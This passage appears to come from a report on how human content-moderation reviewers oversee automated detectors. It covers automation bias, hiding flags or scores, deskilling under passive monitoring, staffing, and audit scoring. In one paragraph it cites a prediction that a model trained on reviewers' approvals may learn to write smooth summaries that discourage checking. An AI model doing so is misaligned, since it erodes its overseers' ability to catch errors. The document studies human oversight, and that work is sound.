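However, other evidence shows that a model's recommendations can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels matched a language model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions. At MIT Solve, 72 of the screeners were employees, sponsors or reviewers of the organisation, and rationales swayed them about as much as they swayed the other 156. Some of these experts may have been right to change their minds.

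Professional reviewers probably defer less than crowd workers on posts that are easy to decide under their policy. But they often don't see those posts, because automated systems handle the clear cases. Ziadeh and Knoche note that people rely most on AI in middling cases, where the evidence conflicts and nothing extreme points to an answer. They also note that searching through text or images is tiring, and that tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted. This differs from the inattention that sets in over long periods of monitoring, though a reviewer can suffer from both.

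### Judging before seeing the flag

The most direct remedy is to have the reviewer reach a verdict before seeing the detector's. Ziadeh and Knoche cite several studies in which people who formed their own view first relied on AI more appropriately and decided more accurately, while those who saw the recommendation first relied on it more. These studies tested medical and other tasks, not content moderation.

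If a moderation queue contains only flagged posts, the reviewer knows before opening a post that the detector flagged it, even if the label and score are hidden. To judge independently, she also needs unflagged posts mixed in, without being able to tell which they are. If one post in five is unflagged, a queue with 1,000 flagged posts has 250 extra posts. At 18 seconds per post, the average for Snapchat's reviewers, these add about 75 minutes to five hours of work. Hiding the label takes even more time, because the reviewer has to consider every rule instead of one.

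The platform could save time by revealing the detector's reasons only when the reviewer disagrees with it. But in a queue of flagged content, she would see them only after rejecting a flag, so she would reconsider only her rejections. Her wrong confirmations would all stand, and the reasons could persuade her to reverse some correct rejections. A fairer design would also show her an argument against removal after some of her confirmations.

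This takes longer, but the platform gets a record of her verdict both before and after she sees the detector's. It can count how often she changes her mind and, on posts with a known answer, how often she changes it for the better. These counts measure her reliance on the detector directly, which a confirmation rate can't do.

### Reasons for and against

Another remedy is to show reviewers the reasons for each verdict and let them decide. In Wang's experiment, workers who saw reasons for both sides gave average scores close to those of workers who saw no explanation. But the labels of individual tweets still changed quite often with the short reasons, and less often with the step-by-step ones.

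The step-by-step pairs, however, averaged 173 words, which take about 43 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. That is more than twice as long as a Snapchat reviewer spent on a whole post. The short pairs averaged 75 words, or about 19 seconds. Of the 300 workers who received the step-by-step pairs, 69 did not scroll to the end. When Wang and colleagues excluded them, the number of changed labels fell further, perhaps because the remaining workers had read both sides, or because people who scroll to the end are more careful anyway.

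Results from other tasks are mixed. In the study by Sekwenz and colleagues, arguments on both sides helped people when the AI was wrong but slowed them down. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people estimating house prices used the evidence more often when a display helped them weigh competing answers than when it gave a recommendation. Removing the recommendation was not enough by itself, since people who saw only an explanation often overlooked it and relied on the details of the house. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), participants who saw evidence for and against made no better decisions than those who had no AI help or other kinds of help. They were also slower than people who worked alone or saw only a recommendation.

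The extra effort makes this remedy poorly suited to an ordinary queue. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends it for rare, high-stakes decisions and warns that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. A platform could reserve the remedy for posts where a mistake would do serious harm or where two reviewers have already disagreed.

### Withholding the rationale or the score

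*Innovating with Generative AI* draws the simplest lesson from the MIT Solve experiment, which is to withhold rationales from people who screen large numbers of items. This saves reading time and removes the text that persuades people to accept bad advice. But it also removes good rationales, such as those Zhang and colleagues wrote themselves, which helped crowd workers recognise veiled insults. Withholding is most attractive when a platform can't tell how often its rationales are wrong. Reviewers still see the flag, however, and in Schroeder's experiment suggestions changed people's labels without any rationale.

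Withholding the score is just as easy. A high score may discourage a reviewer from rejecting a flag, and she can rarely check whether the score is accurate enough to rely on. The participants in the study by Carvallo and colleagues felt no less confident with random probabilities than with real ones, so many reviewers may not use a score well even when it is accurate. The platform can still use the score to decide which posts need review, but it would have to shuffle those posts, because reviewers may soon learn that the posts at the top of a sorted queue have the highest scores. Withholding the score would be easy to test with the two shares that make up d′, but direct evidence from moderation is scarce.

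The design of the review form can also influence reviewers' decisions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had given to tables of emissions data. Some only had to mark a label as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply the right label left more errors uncorrected but changed fewer labels that had been right, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. A moderation form that requires a written reason only for rejecting a flag would probably lead reviewers to confirm more flags. The effect on their accuracy would depend on how many of the flags were right.

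A platform also can't count on reviewers to adjust on their own as they get to know a system. In the same experiment, the accuracy of the AI's labels on the first three screens had no effect on how people treated its labels on the next seven. People who disliked AI and automation changed more correct labels, but they were more accurate overall because they left fewer of the AI's errors in place.

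## What passive monitoring does to comprehension

Reviewers who confirm flags too readily can still see the posts in question. As platforms hand more decisions to software, some reviewers will stop seeing most posts and will instead watch the system, stepping in when something looks wrong. Whether they can still explain and correct its decisions may depend on how often they judge posts themselves.

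### Judging, confirming and watching

One difference between a reviewer's possible roles is what happens to the tablets post if she does nothing. If she judges every item herself, the post has no verdict until she reaches it. If she confirms or rejects flags, the post waits in the queue. If she watches a dashboard, the software removes the post and the removal stands unless she reverses it. Only the dashboard job is passive monitoring. The conditional delegation that Lai and colleagues tested falls between confirming flags and watching a dashboard, because people decide in advance where the model may act alone.

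Confirming flags can become almost as passive as watching. A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute and confirms the tablets flag in two seconds has just enough time to read the eight-word caption, but not to study the photograph or consider whether an exception applies. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight, even though nothing can happen without her approval.

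Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the same habit, "approval fatigue", among users of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and ask for permission along the way. They also warn that if developers train a system on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage checking, making the habit worse. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, but a platform that trained a model to write rationales its reviewers accept would run the same risk.

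### Losing track of a system

Researchers who study pilots and other operators use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is going on around her. It consists of noticing what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next.

Suppose the reviewer from the tablets case now watches a dashboard for drug sales, and automatic removals fall from 4,000 a day to 2,800. The dashboard helps her notice the fall, but not understand it or anticipate what comes next. To understand it, she has to know whether sellers have left or have only changed their wording so that the detector misses them. She also has to know how the detector behaves to anticipate the effects of any response. For example, if engineers lower the threshold, the system may start removing advertisements for paperbacks.

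People who have been watching an automated system often perform poorly when they have to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that Endsley and Kiris (1995) were mainly concerned with a loop of information, not of control. A reviewer may have a button that restores any removed post and still lack the information to know when to press it.

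This loss of comprehension is different from vigilance decline, the tendency to miss rare events more often the longer one watches for them, which psychologists have studied since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. A break can restore a reviewer's attention, but she still won't know what sellers have been writing for the past month.

Mitchell and colleagues trace the long-term worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation". The more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. Applied to reviewers, the argument runs:

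1. People keep up their understanding of a task by doing it.
2. Passive monitoring takes away the doing.
3. So people who only monitor will gradually lose the ability to explain and correct the system's decisions.

The second premise is nearly true by definition, although a monitor can choose to open some posts. The first premise needs evidence, and the conclusion covers several abilities that may not decline together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways human oversight can succeed. People can take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or work with it to do better than either could alone.

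Reviewers need to know the policy and how sellers write to take over a broken drug-sales queue, and they also need to know a working detector's weaknesses to improve on it. Even reviewers who judge every flag seem to know little about those weaknesses, so the main danger of passive monitoring is that reviewers will forget the policy and fall behind on sellers' current slang.

### Learning less with an assistant

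The best recent experiment on the first premise is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which studied developers learning Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year (InfoQ, 2026). Only some had an AI assistant. Each participant completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz.

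Participants with the assistant scored 50% on average, and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that published the trial. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unaided group's score, though summaries often give it as "17% lower". The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. A reviewer has to do something very similar when she corrects a detector.

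Among participants who used the assistant, those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, so the stronger or more curious programmers may have been the ones who asked conceptual questions.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, finds a similar pattern across other trials. In one, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but they scored 17% lower than the control group on a later exam without GPT-4. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions improved even more during practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised participants' scores when they later worked without it. Fan suggests that results depend on whether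 the person or the AI does the thinking, but stresses that researchers have randomised only the tools, not how much thinking people did with them.

A written rationale on a flag is more like a solution than a hint because it includes both the verdict and the reason, while a highlight is closer to a hint. If Fan is right, reviewers would learn more about a policy from a highlight, even when they reach the correct verdict faster with a rationale, but none of these trials tested that.

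All of this evidence concerns people acquiring a skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reserves the word "deskilling" for the gradual loss of a skill someone already had. An experienced reviewer who moves to a dashboard risks deskilling in her knowledge of the policy, while a recruit who starts there may never acquire it. This could become a practical problem for Meta, which compares its new systems with its most experienced reviewers and will still need such reviewers in ten years.

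### Two studies of colonoscopy

Two studies of doctors give a better idea of what happens to an established skill. Both involved software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021. Whether doctors used the software depended on the date of the examination, so they still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

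*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Unaided examinations that found a growth | Before the software | Afterwards | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
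| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means doctors found growths less often after using the software. The Polish study counted adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the Norwegian one counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

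The Polish drop may have other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the clinics introduced the software, so the doctors may have been busier. The real increase was larger, because Budzyń and colleagues left the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change out of their count. The later patients were slightly younger, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

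Pedersen and colleagues found no deskilling, but their Norwegian trial can't rule it out. The lower end of the interval for experienced doctors, 0.76, would mean a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain because three of the seven did at most 25 examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian trial deserves more weight because it was planned in advance and followed the same doctors for longer. The case for skill loss among experienced doctors is therefore weaker than it appeared from the Polish figures.

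Neither study tested passive monitoring, because the doctors still steered the camera and examined the bowel themselves while the software added marks to what they saw. Their work was closer to reviewing content with highlights than to watching a dashboard. A person who stops looking might lose more, but these studies can't show how much.

### How far this applies to content review

An air traffic controller has to follow many aircraft over time, and one who loses track of them can't catch up by looking at a single plane. Posts are mostly short and separate, so a reviewer who ignored Monday's queue can still read the tablets caption on Tuesday and see an offer to sell. Lapses in attention are therefore easier to recover from in content review than in air traffic control, which weakens the argument from automation research.

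But the meaning of a post often depends on things outside it, such as the slang and cultural background that left Snapchat's reviewers unsure. People learn these by reading posts. Someone who reviews posts for drug sales but has spent six months watching a dashboard instead of reading them may still know the policy but not recognise the latest slang for a tablet.

Reviewers who judge every post may not pay close attention either. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) compares moderation to assembly-line work, with short, highly repetitive tasks that are often boring. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) cites research in which moderators shrank images and switched off the sound to make disturbing content more bearable. With the sound off, a reviewer may miss a spoken threat. Automation might therefore reduce comprehension less than it would in a job where people normally pay full attention, and it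 spares reviewers some of the harm. For graphic violence that software already recognises reliably, that protection may justify some loss of comprehension.

A dashboard can also show reviewers what they would not learn from their own queues. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and have it retrained or redesigned. The bug that more than doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025 would be hard to recognise from a few dozen posts but could stand out in a chart of successful appeals.

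There is even a case against having people check individual verdicts when the software is good. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding people lowered performance. A platform could reasonably ask its staff to look for changes in the system and leave most individual posts alone, though they would still need to open enough posts to find out what a change in the chart means.

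### Eight tutors and 159 students

In the closest recent study of people overseeing a system over a long period, Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a statistics course at a German university for three months. Besides their usual teaching, the tutors had to read chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and write feedback on at least five conversations a week. The assistant had already replied to the students, so the tutors could influence only its future answers.

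The tutors called the work boring, tedious and tiring, though a professional reviewer would get through the same workload early in the day. This suggests that volume alone doesn't explain the monotony of oversight. Their main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. They also disagreed about what the assistant was supposed to do, and one tutor noticed having criticised opposite faults in different chats.

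Despite practice between weeks 5 and 9, only one of the eight tutors rated their own mastery higher. The researchers then added five features to the review screen, including a filter for choosing chats and comments on the tutors' feedback, and revised the assistant's instructions to reflect what the tutors had written. Afterward, seven tutors' mastery ratings rose and the other's stayed the same. Because the researchers made all these changes together and had no comparison group, it is impossible to tell which of them helped.

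A feeling of mastery is also poor evidence of understanding, as the studies of stockings and flush toilets showed. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. Their study is more useful as a warning that reviewers, whether they judge posts or watch charts, have little to learn from if they never find out what became of their decisions.

People may also resist becoming monitors. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weak points and concentrate on those, but to do so they wanted to know more about how it reached its grades.

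### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have placed content reviewers in all three roles and tested what they understood. A platform could run one using posts it has already ruled on, so the results wouldn't affect anyone's account.

A study of passive monitoring would first test a group of professional reviewers without any software, then randomly assign them to judge posts, confirm flags or watch a dashboard for eight weeks. A fourth group would see the same posts as the judges for the same length of time, along with the detector's verdicts, but make no decisions. Without this group, researchers couldn't tell whether any decline in the dashboard group came from not making decisions or from seeing fewer posts.

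In week 6, engineers would secretly introduce a fault, such as making the detector flag every post with a number before "message me". The researchers would record how long each group took to notice the fault and whether anyone could describe it. At the end, all four groups would judge new posts unaided, give the reason for each violation and predict how the detector would treat edited versions of the posts.

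If the effect were as large as in the programmers' trial, the study would need about 30 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it between any two groups. If the effect were half as large, the study would need about 120 per group.

### Test items, rotation and reasons

Mitchell and colleagues collect many proposals for keeping overseers engaged, without testing them. Three would suit a moderation queue.

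The platform can plant flags it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewer rejects. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed items should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But the platform should not act on the results of only a handful of test items. With ten items, a reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors will still miss two or more about a quarter of the time. With 50 items, she has only about a 2% chance of missing ten or more, while a reviewer who catches 60% will almost certainly miss that many. At 18 seconds each, 50 items take 15 minutes, which the platform can spread over several weeks.

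Planted items need not expose reviewers to more disturbing material, because a harmless post with a false flag works well. They must look like ordinary flags, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test. Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for reviewers whose decisions get faster while their approval rate stays the same. This could reflect fading attention or growing skill, and only items with known answers can show which. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such records are a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use against staff.

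Planted items reveal a loss of attention but do little to restore knowledge. Rotation is meant to restore it by regularly giving reviewers posts without flags, scores or rationales. It also gives the platform verdicts that the detector has not influenced, which the platform needs for an unbiased estimate of precision. But the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that rotation maintains skill. After the software arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the study without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the software caused that fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

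Reviewers would probably learn more from judging posts unaided if they then saw the detector's verdict and, where possible, the outcome of any appeal. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and their skills improved considerably. The participants did the task themselves and the software commented on their attempts. A platform could do the same with last month's posts. A reviewer would judge the tablets, see that the detector agreed, then judge the paperbacks and find that it had flagged those too.

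Asking the reviewer for a reason before she confirms each flag is the most direct way to keep her thinking about the ground for it. Unlike a reviewer who judges the post before seeing the flag, she already knows the detector's verdict and has to show what supports it. A bare "Why?" may not achieve much. In another trial that Fan reports, 329 students received different kinds of feedback over a semester, and those given only prompts to reflect had far lower odds of revising their work than those given specific directions. A better form would have the reviewer mark the words that show a sale and say whether an exception applies. It should also ask for a reason when she rejects a flag, since otherwise rejecting becomes the quicker choice.

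If a reviewer takes ten seconds to give a reason for each flag, 1,000 flags need almost three extra hours. Asking for a reason on a random tenth of them would cut this to about 17 minutes. If the question appeared only after she had chosen a verdict and before she could submit it, she would have to read every post as if she might need to explain it.

More simply, the person at the dashboard needs to read posts. In about half an hour each day, she could judge 50 of the system's removals and 50 posts that scored just below the threshold. Fifty removals are too few to measure precision closely. If 10% of removals were wrong, she could expect about five mistakes but could easily see anywhere from one to nine. By reading the posts below the threshold, however, she could learn within a few days that the missing 1,200 drug adverts had not gone away, and what their sellers now write instead of "message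 me".

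## Workload and the errors reviewers make

Reviewers have little time to spare, even for half an hour of reading a day, and several platforms have cut their review staff in Europe since 2024. The time a reviewer has for a post limits how much of it she can read, and the mix of posts in her queue affects which mistakes she makes.

### How many flags fit into a shift

In the Snapchat experiment, reviewers averaged 18.14 seconds per post, or about 198 posts an hour. With tags, they averaged 16.80 seconds, or about 214 posts an hour. Over seven hours of actual reviewing, that would raise the total from roughly 1,390 posts to 1,500.

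A real shift may be quite different from the experiment, which used short text posts. A working reviewer may also have to watch a video, open the thread or find the exact rule. In *The Trauma Floor* (2019), the journalist Casey Newton described Facebook reviewers at a contractor in Phoenix who spent less than 30 seconds on each item and handled up to 400 a day. At 30 seconds each, 400 items take three hours and 20 minutes, so deciding can't have filled the whole shift. Newton's account is seven years old, and platforms rarely publish their quotas.

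Platforms do publish staff numbers, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires it. TikTok had 3,738 moderation staff for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in EU* (2026). The fall happened before the latest half-year, when TikTok added 64 people. Hutchinson's *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (2026) also contrasts the growing audience with the shrinking staff. Meta reported about 7,700 EU moderators in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report, according to the trade site Social Media Today.

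These totals reflect contractors closing or shrinking whole sites. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that the Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, when its contract with Meta ended. The Irish Times' *Meta contractor Covalen plans to make 700 workers redundant at Dublin operation* (2026) reports that Covalen proposed cutting 700 of about 2,000 jobs, having already cut more than 300 that year. Not all of Covalen's staff review content, but turnover at the site was so high that people who lost their jobs routinely received very small payoffs. When reviewers leave early, their knowledge of the policy and the slang goes with them.

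Fewer reviewers don't necessarily mean more work for each, because software now makes many of the decisions. The published figures are too incomplete to show whether each reviewer's workload has grown. For example, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 169 million TikTok decisions in the EU's public database for the second half of 2025, of which 91% were fully automated. If people had a part in the other 15 million, and about 3,670 staff shared them over 120 working days, each handled about 35 a day, which would take under eleven minutes at Snapchat's pace.

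TikTok's staff do more work than the database records. It covers only decisions to restrict something, so it leaves out every flag a reviewer rejected. It also leaves out some restrictions, since TikTok's own report for the same period counts 259 million actions taken on its own initiative. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether a TikTok reviewer's daily load is light or very heavy.

Staffing figures by language are even harder to interpret. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube listed 6,024 moderators as working in no particular language, without explaining what that meant, and that X reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. Platforms may count a person once for each language they speak. Meta also has some of its Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking moderators review posts from outside the EU, so its count for those languages overstates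 the capacity available to Spain and Portugal.

Average workloads don't show how hard it is to staff review in small languages. Suppose a language produces 300 flags a day. At 198 flags an hour, one person could review them in about an hour and a half, but covering all 168 hours of the week takes nearly five people on 35-hour contracts. A platform with only one reviewer for that language must let urgent overnight flags wait until morning or send them to someone who reads a translation.

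### A harder queue

Filtering out easy posts cuts the number of posts faster than it cuts the work. Take an invented queue of 1,000 posts, of which 400 are easy and take 8 seconds each. The other 600 are hard and take 25 seconds. The reviewer judges 98% of the easy posts correctly and 85% of the hard ones. Then a filter like Google's removes the easy posts before she sees them:

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
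|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 600 |
| Average time per post | 18.2 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Posts per hour | 198 | 144 |
| Total time | 5.1 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Correct verdicts | 90.2% | 85% |

The queue is 40% shorter, but total review time has fallen by only 18%. The reviewer's average speed and accuracy have dropped, although she judges each kind of post as quickly and accurately as before. If her manager keeps the old target of 198 posts an hour, she has an average of 18 seconds for posts that need 25. She will probably make up the time by skipping steps that seem optional, such as opening the thread or checking an exception.

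How much harder the queue gets depends on which posts the filter takes out of it. A filter that takes out only harmless posts leaves the blatant violations, which are also quick to judge. Meta's thresholds take out both kinds of easy post. A platform that compares its reviewers' error rate with last year's, or with a language model's, therefore has to measure both rates on the same posts, because the filter may otherwise account for the difference.

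### Error and disagreement

Some posts have no correct verdict, which the table doesn't account for. A reviewer who clears the tablets post because she overlooked "20 left" has made an error, and would admit it if a colleague pointed to the words. But if two experienced reviewers who know the policy equally well disagree about whether a joke about a politician demeans his religion, neither has overlooked anything. The policy is unclear on that point, so taking more care won't settle the question.

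A platform can roughly separate reviewers' mistakes from disagreements over the policy by giving a post to ten experienced reviewers who work independently and without a time limit. If nine agree, the tenth has probably made a mistake. If they split six to four, the four answers shouldn't be counted as errors until whoever writes the policy decides the question. Even a unanimous answer can be wrong, because ten people can share a blind spot. When non-Black annotators disagreed about veiled racism in posts that Gunturi and colleagues had collected, the researchers used the labels of Black workshop participants as the standard. That was a decision about whose reading should count, and a majority vote might have produced different labels.

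Quality scores tend to blur all this. Typically a second person judges a sample of a reviewer's posts, and the score is the share on which the two agree. Newton's reviewers had a target of 95%. Suppose that one post in five is a matter of opinion, on which 60% of good reviewers would remove the post and 40% would leave it. Two of them will agree on such a post 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A reviewer who never makes a mistake on the other four posts, paired with an equally faultless auditor, will score

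0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 52% = 90.4%.

The reviewer misses the target every month without making any errors. The reliable way to raise her score is to learn what the auditor tends to say, which isn't the same as learning the policy. If the auditor sees the flag before judging, the reviewer may end up matching the detector.

Chance also makes weekly scores unfair. With 50 audited posts a week, a reviewer whose true rate of agreement is exactly 95% will fall below the target in about 46% of weeks. Managers who coach or discipline reviewers based on these scores are often reacting to random variation.

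The standard reviewers apply can also change. Measured nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the rise to reviewer training. The old labels may have missed many violations, or the training may have changed which pictures counted as violations. If the training changed the standard, labels that were correct in September would have counted as mistakes by December.

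### Mistakes the reviewer shares with the software

A reviewer catches more of the detector's errors when her own errors fall on different posts. Suppose she would wrongly remove 10% of harmless posts picked at random. If her errors were independent of the detector's, she would remove 100 of every 1,000 harmless posts it flagged. But a wrongly flagged post usually contains something alarming, such as a slur in quotation marks, which may mislead her too. If it does so half the time, she wrongly removes 500.

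Zhang and colleagues tested crowd workers on veiled insults that a classifier had got wrong. Without help, the workers judged only about 57% correctly. Strict scoring explains part of that low figure, but the posts were clearly hard for people too.

Software can also repeat a reviewer's mistake and send it back to her for review. The Oversight Board's *Colombian Police Cartoon* decision (2022) describes a cartoon about police violence that Meta had wrongly added to a bank of forbidden images. Software then removed every copy it found. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. Reviewers had corrected the error on about two hundred individual posts, but nobody had told the people who maintained the bank.

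Wrongly clearing a real violation is harder to detect than wrongly removing a harmless post, because the person who posted it has no reason to complain. Gunturi and colleagues cite research that found Reddit's moderators removed only one in 20 comments that broke widely shared norms in 2016, and one in ten in 2020. Moderators probably never saw most of the rest, so these figures reflect the whole moderation system more than anyone's judgement. They suggest that reviewers see only a small and unrepresentative part of what breaks the rules.

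### Missing context

The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes two cases that show how much a verdict can depend on one detail. In one, a Brazilian woman's health campaign on Instagram used eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, some with visible nipples. Meta's policy allowed nudity for medical purposes, and the picture had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese, but a nudity classifier removed it. Meta later improved its detection of text in images. In 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send reviewers about 2,500 posts that software would previously have removed. A reviewer can keep such a post up only if she, or someone helping her, can read the caption in the picture.

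In the other case, Meta made the opposite error and left a Polish Facebook post up until the Board intervened. The post showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a line about curtains that hang themselves and a mention of spring cleaning. It contained no slur, so a reader had to recognise the colours and connect them with the text to see that it urged transgender people to kill themselves. The author's profile, in which he described himself as transphobic, would have helped, but a reviewer with a quota may not open it.

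Posts that report or condemn abuse are easily mistaken for abuse. People often tell the Oversight Board that Meta has removed posts in which they condemned or mocked hate speech, and the Board attributes these removals to automated systems "and sometimes human reviewers" who could not tell the difference. Gunturi and colleagues describe similar complaints from Black users of Facebook and Nextdoor, who have lost posts about their experiences of racism and sometimes access to their accounts for hours or days. Their experiment measured how well a classifier separates insults from accounts of insults, but nobody seems to have measured how well professional reviewers do this under time pressure. The Board wants users to be able to explain their purpose when they appeal, which would give reviewers the information they lack.

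Telling reviewers about a writer's dialect can change their judgment. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked people to judge tweets written in African American English, and those who were told about the dialect were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive. A platform could show reviewers a similar note, but if software guesses the dialect, it is also guessing the writer's race, and some reviewers might use that against the writer. Pressure seems to make these misjudgments worse. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, cite field research in which moderators with vague policies and heavy workloads were stricter with people who wrote bluntly or in everyday speech.

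Little is known about whether reviewers do worse in some languages, since platforms barely report even their software's accuracy by language. The EU asks platforms for the accuracy of automated moderation in each of its 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram supplied figures for all 24, and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, so it could hide a serious weakness in one of them. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts.

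### Siding with the stronger party

Some flags begin when one user complains about another, and the reviewer has to decide whom to believe. Li and colleagues tested what sways people in such disputes. They took 100 real arguments between customers and businesses from Dianping, a Chinese review site similar to Yelp, and added one element to one side's statement, such as an appeal to platform rules or an offer of a refund. Fifty users of such platforms each judged 70 disputes, half of them without help.

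Five of the ten elements moved the unaided judges towards the business: citing a rule, threatening consequences, offering or asking for compensation, using technical language, and writing more. These often favoured the business whichever side used them. For example, people took a business's threat as official but a customer's threat as an outburst. Offers of and requests for compensation had the largest effect, raising the share of "support the merchant" verdicts by 15.5 percentage points.

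The evidence is strongest for threats and compensation, the only elements that would pass a strict correction for the number of tests. With ten tests at the usual 5% level, we can expect an occasional false alarm. The same test statistic, 4.375, also appears for three different comparisons, which looks like a copying error. The judges had a week for their 70 disputes, so the study shows what people do when they aren't in a hurry.

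The researchers wrote suggestions for the other 25 judges, using the votes and reasons of Dianping's own users, but the judges believed the suggestions came from an AI. These judges were less influenced than the unaided group by threats, compensation, technical language and length, apparently because the suggestions drew their attention back to the dispute. But they were more influenced by cited rules, and also by links to outside sources, which were empty and had not swayed the unaided group. One participant mistakenly believed the AI had verified a citation and said this made it seem more trustworthy.

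Suggestions that only criticised the other side's case shifted people's judgements towards the customer, while those that only praised one side, or combined praise with criticism, had no significant effect. A reviewer weighing a company's polished complaint against a user's angry reply might therefore benefit from a sentence on what is wrong with the complaint.

A bare flag can also reduce how much a user's status influences reviewers. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied the volunteers who check new edits on Wikipedia. These moderators tend to be suspicious of people who have no account or no profile page, and to overlook damage by established editors. Their list of recent edits shows these signs of status alongside flags from software that scores how likely an edit is to be damaging.

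The software flags an edit once its score passes a threshold. An edit just above the threshold is almost the same as one just below it, so if moderators treat the two differently, the flag is the likely cause. The researchers found that moderators undid flagged edits more often, and that the flag made the most difference for established editors, whose work would otherwise have received less scrutiny. Other people were also less likely to reverse the moderators' decisions on flagged edits.

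That made moderation fairer in one respect, since damage by trusted people became easier to see. It is less clear that the decisions became more accurate. Other editors may have left the decisions alone because they were right, or because the flag influenced those editors too. The method also measures the effect only near the thresholds, and the researchers call the relationship between flags and fairness complex. A detector biased against newcomers would flag them more often in the first place.

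### When violations are rare

Rarity can push a reviewer's mistakes in either direction. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%. They had got used to finding nothing and stopped searching too soon.

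Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found nearly the opposite in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. People saw coloured dots one at a time and said whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. In other versions, people also widened their categories of threatening faces and unethical research proposals when these became rare. Warning them about the effect did not prevent it.

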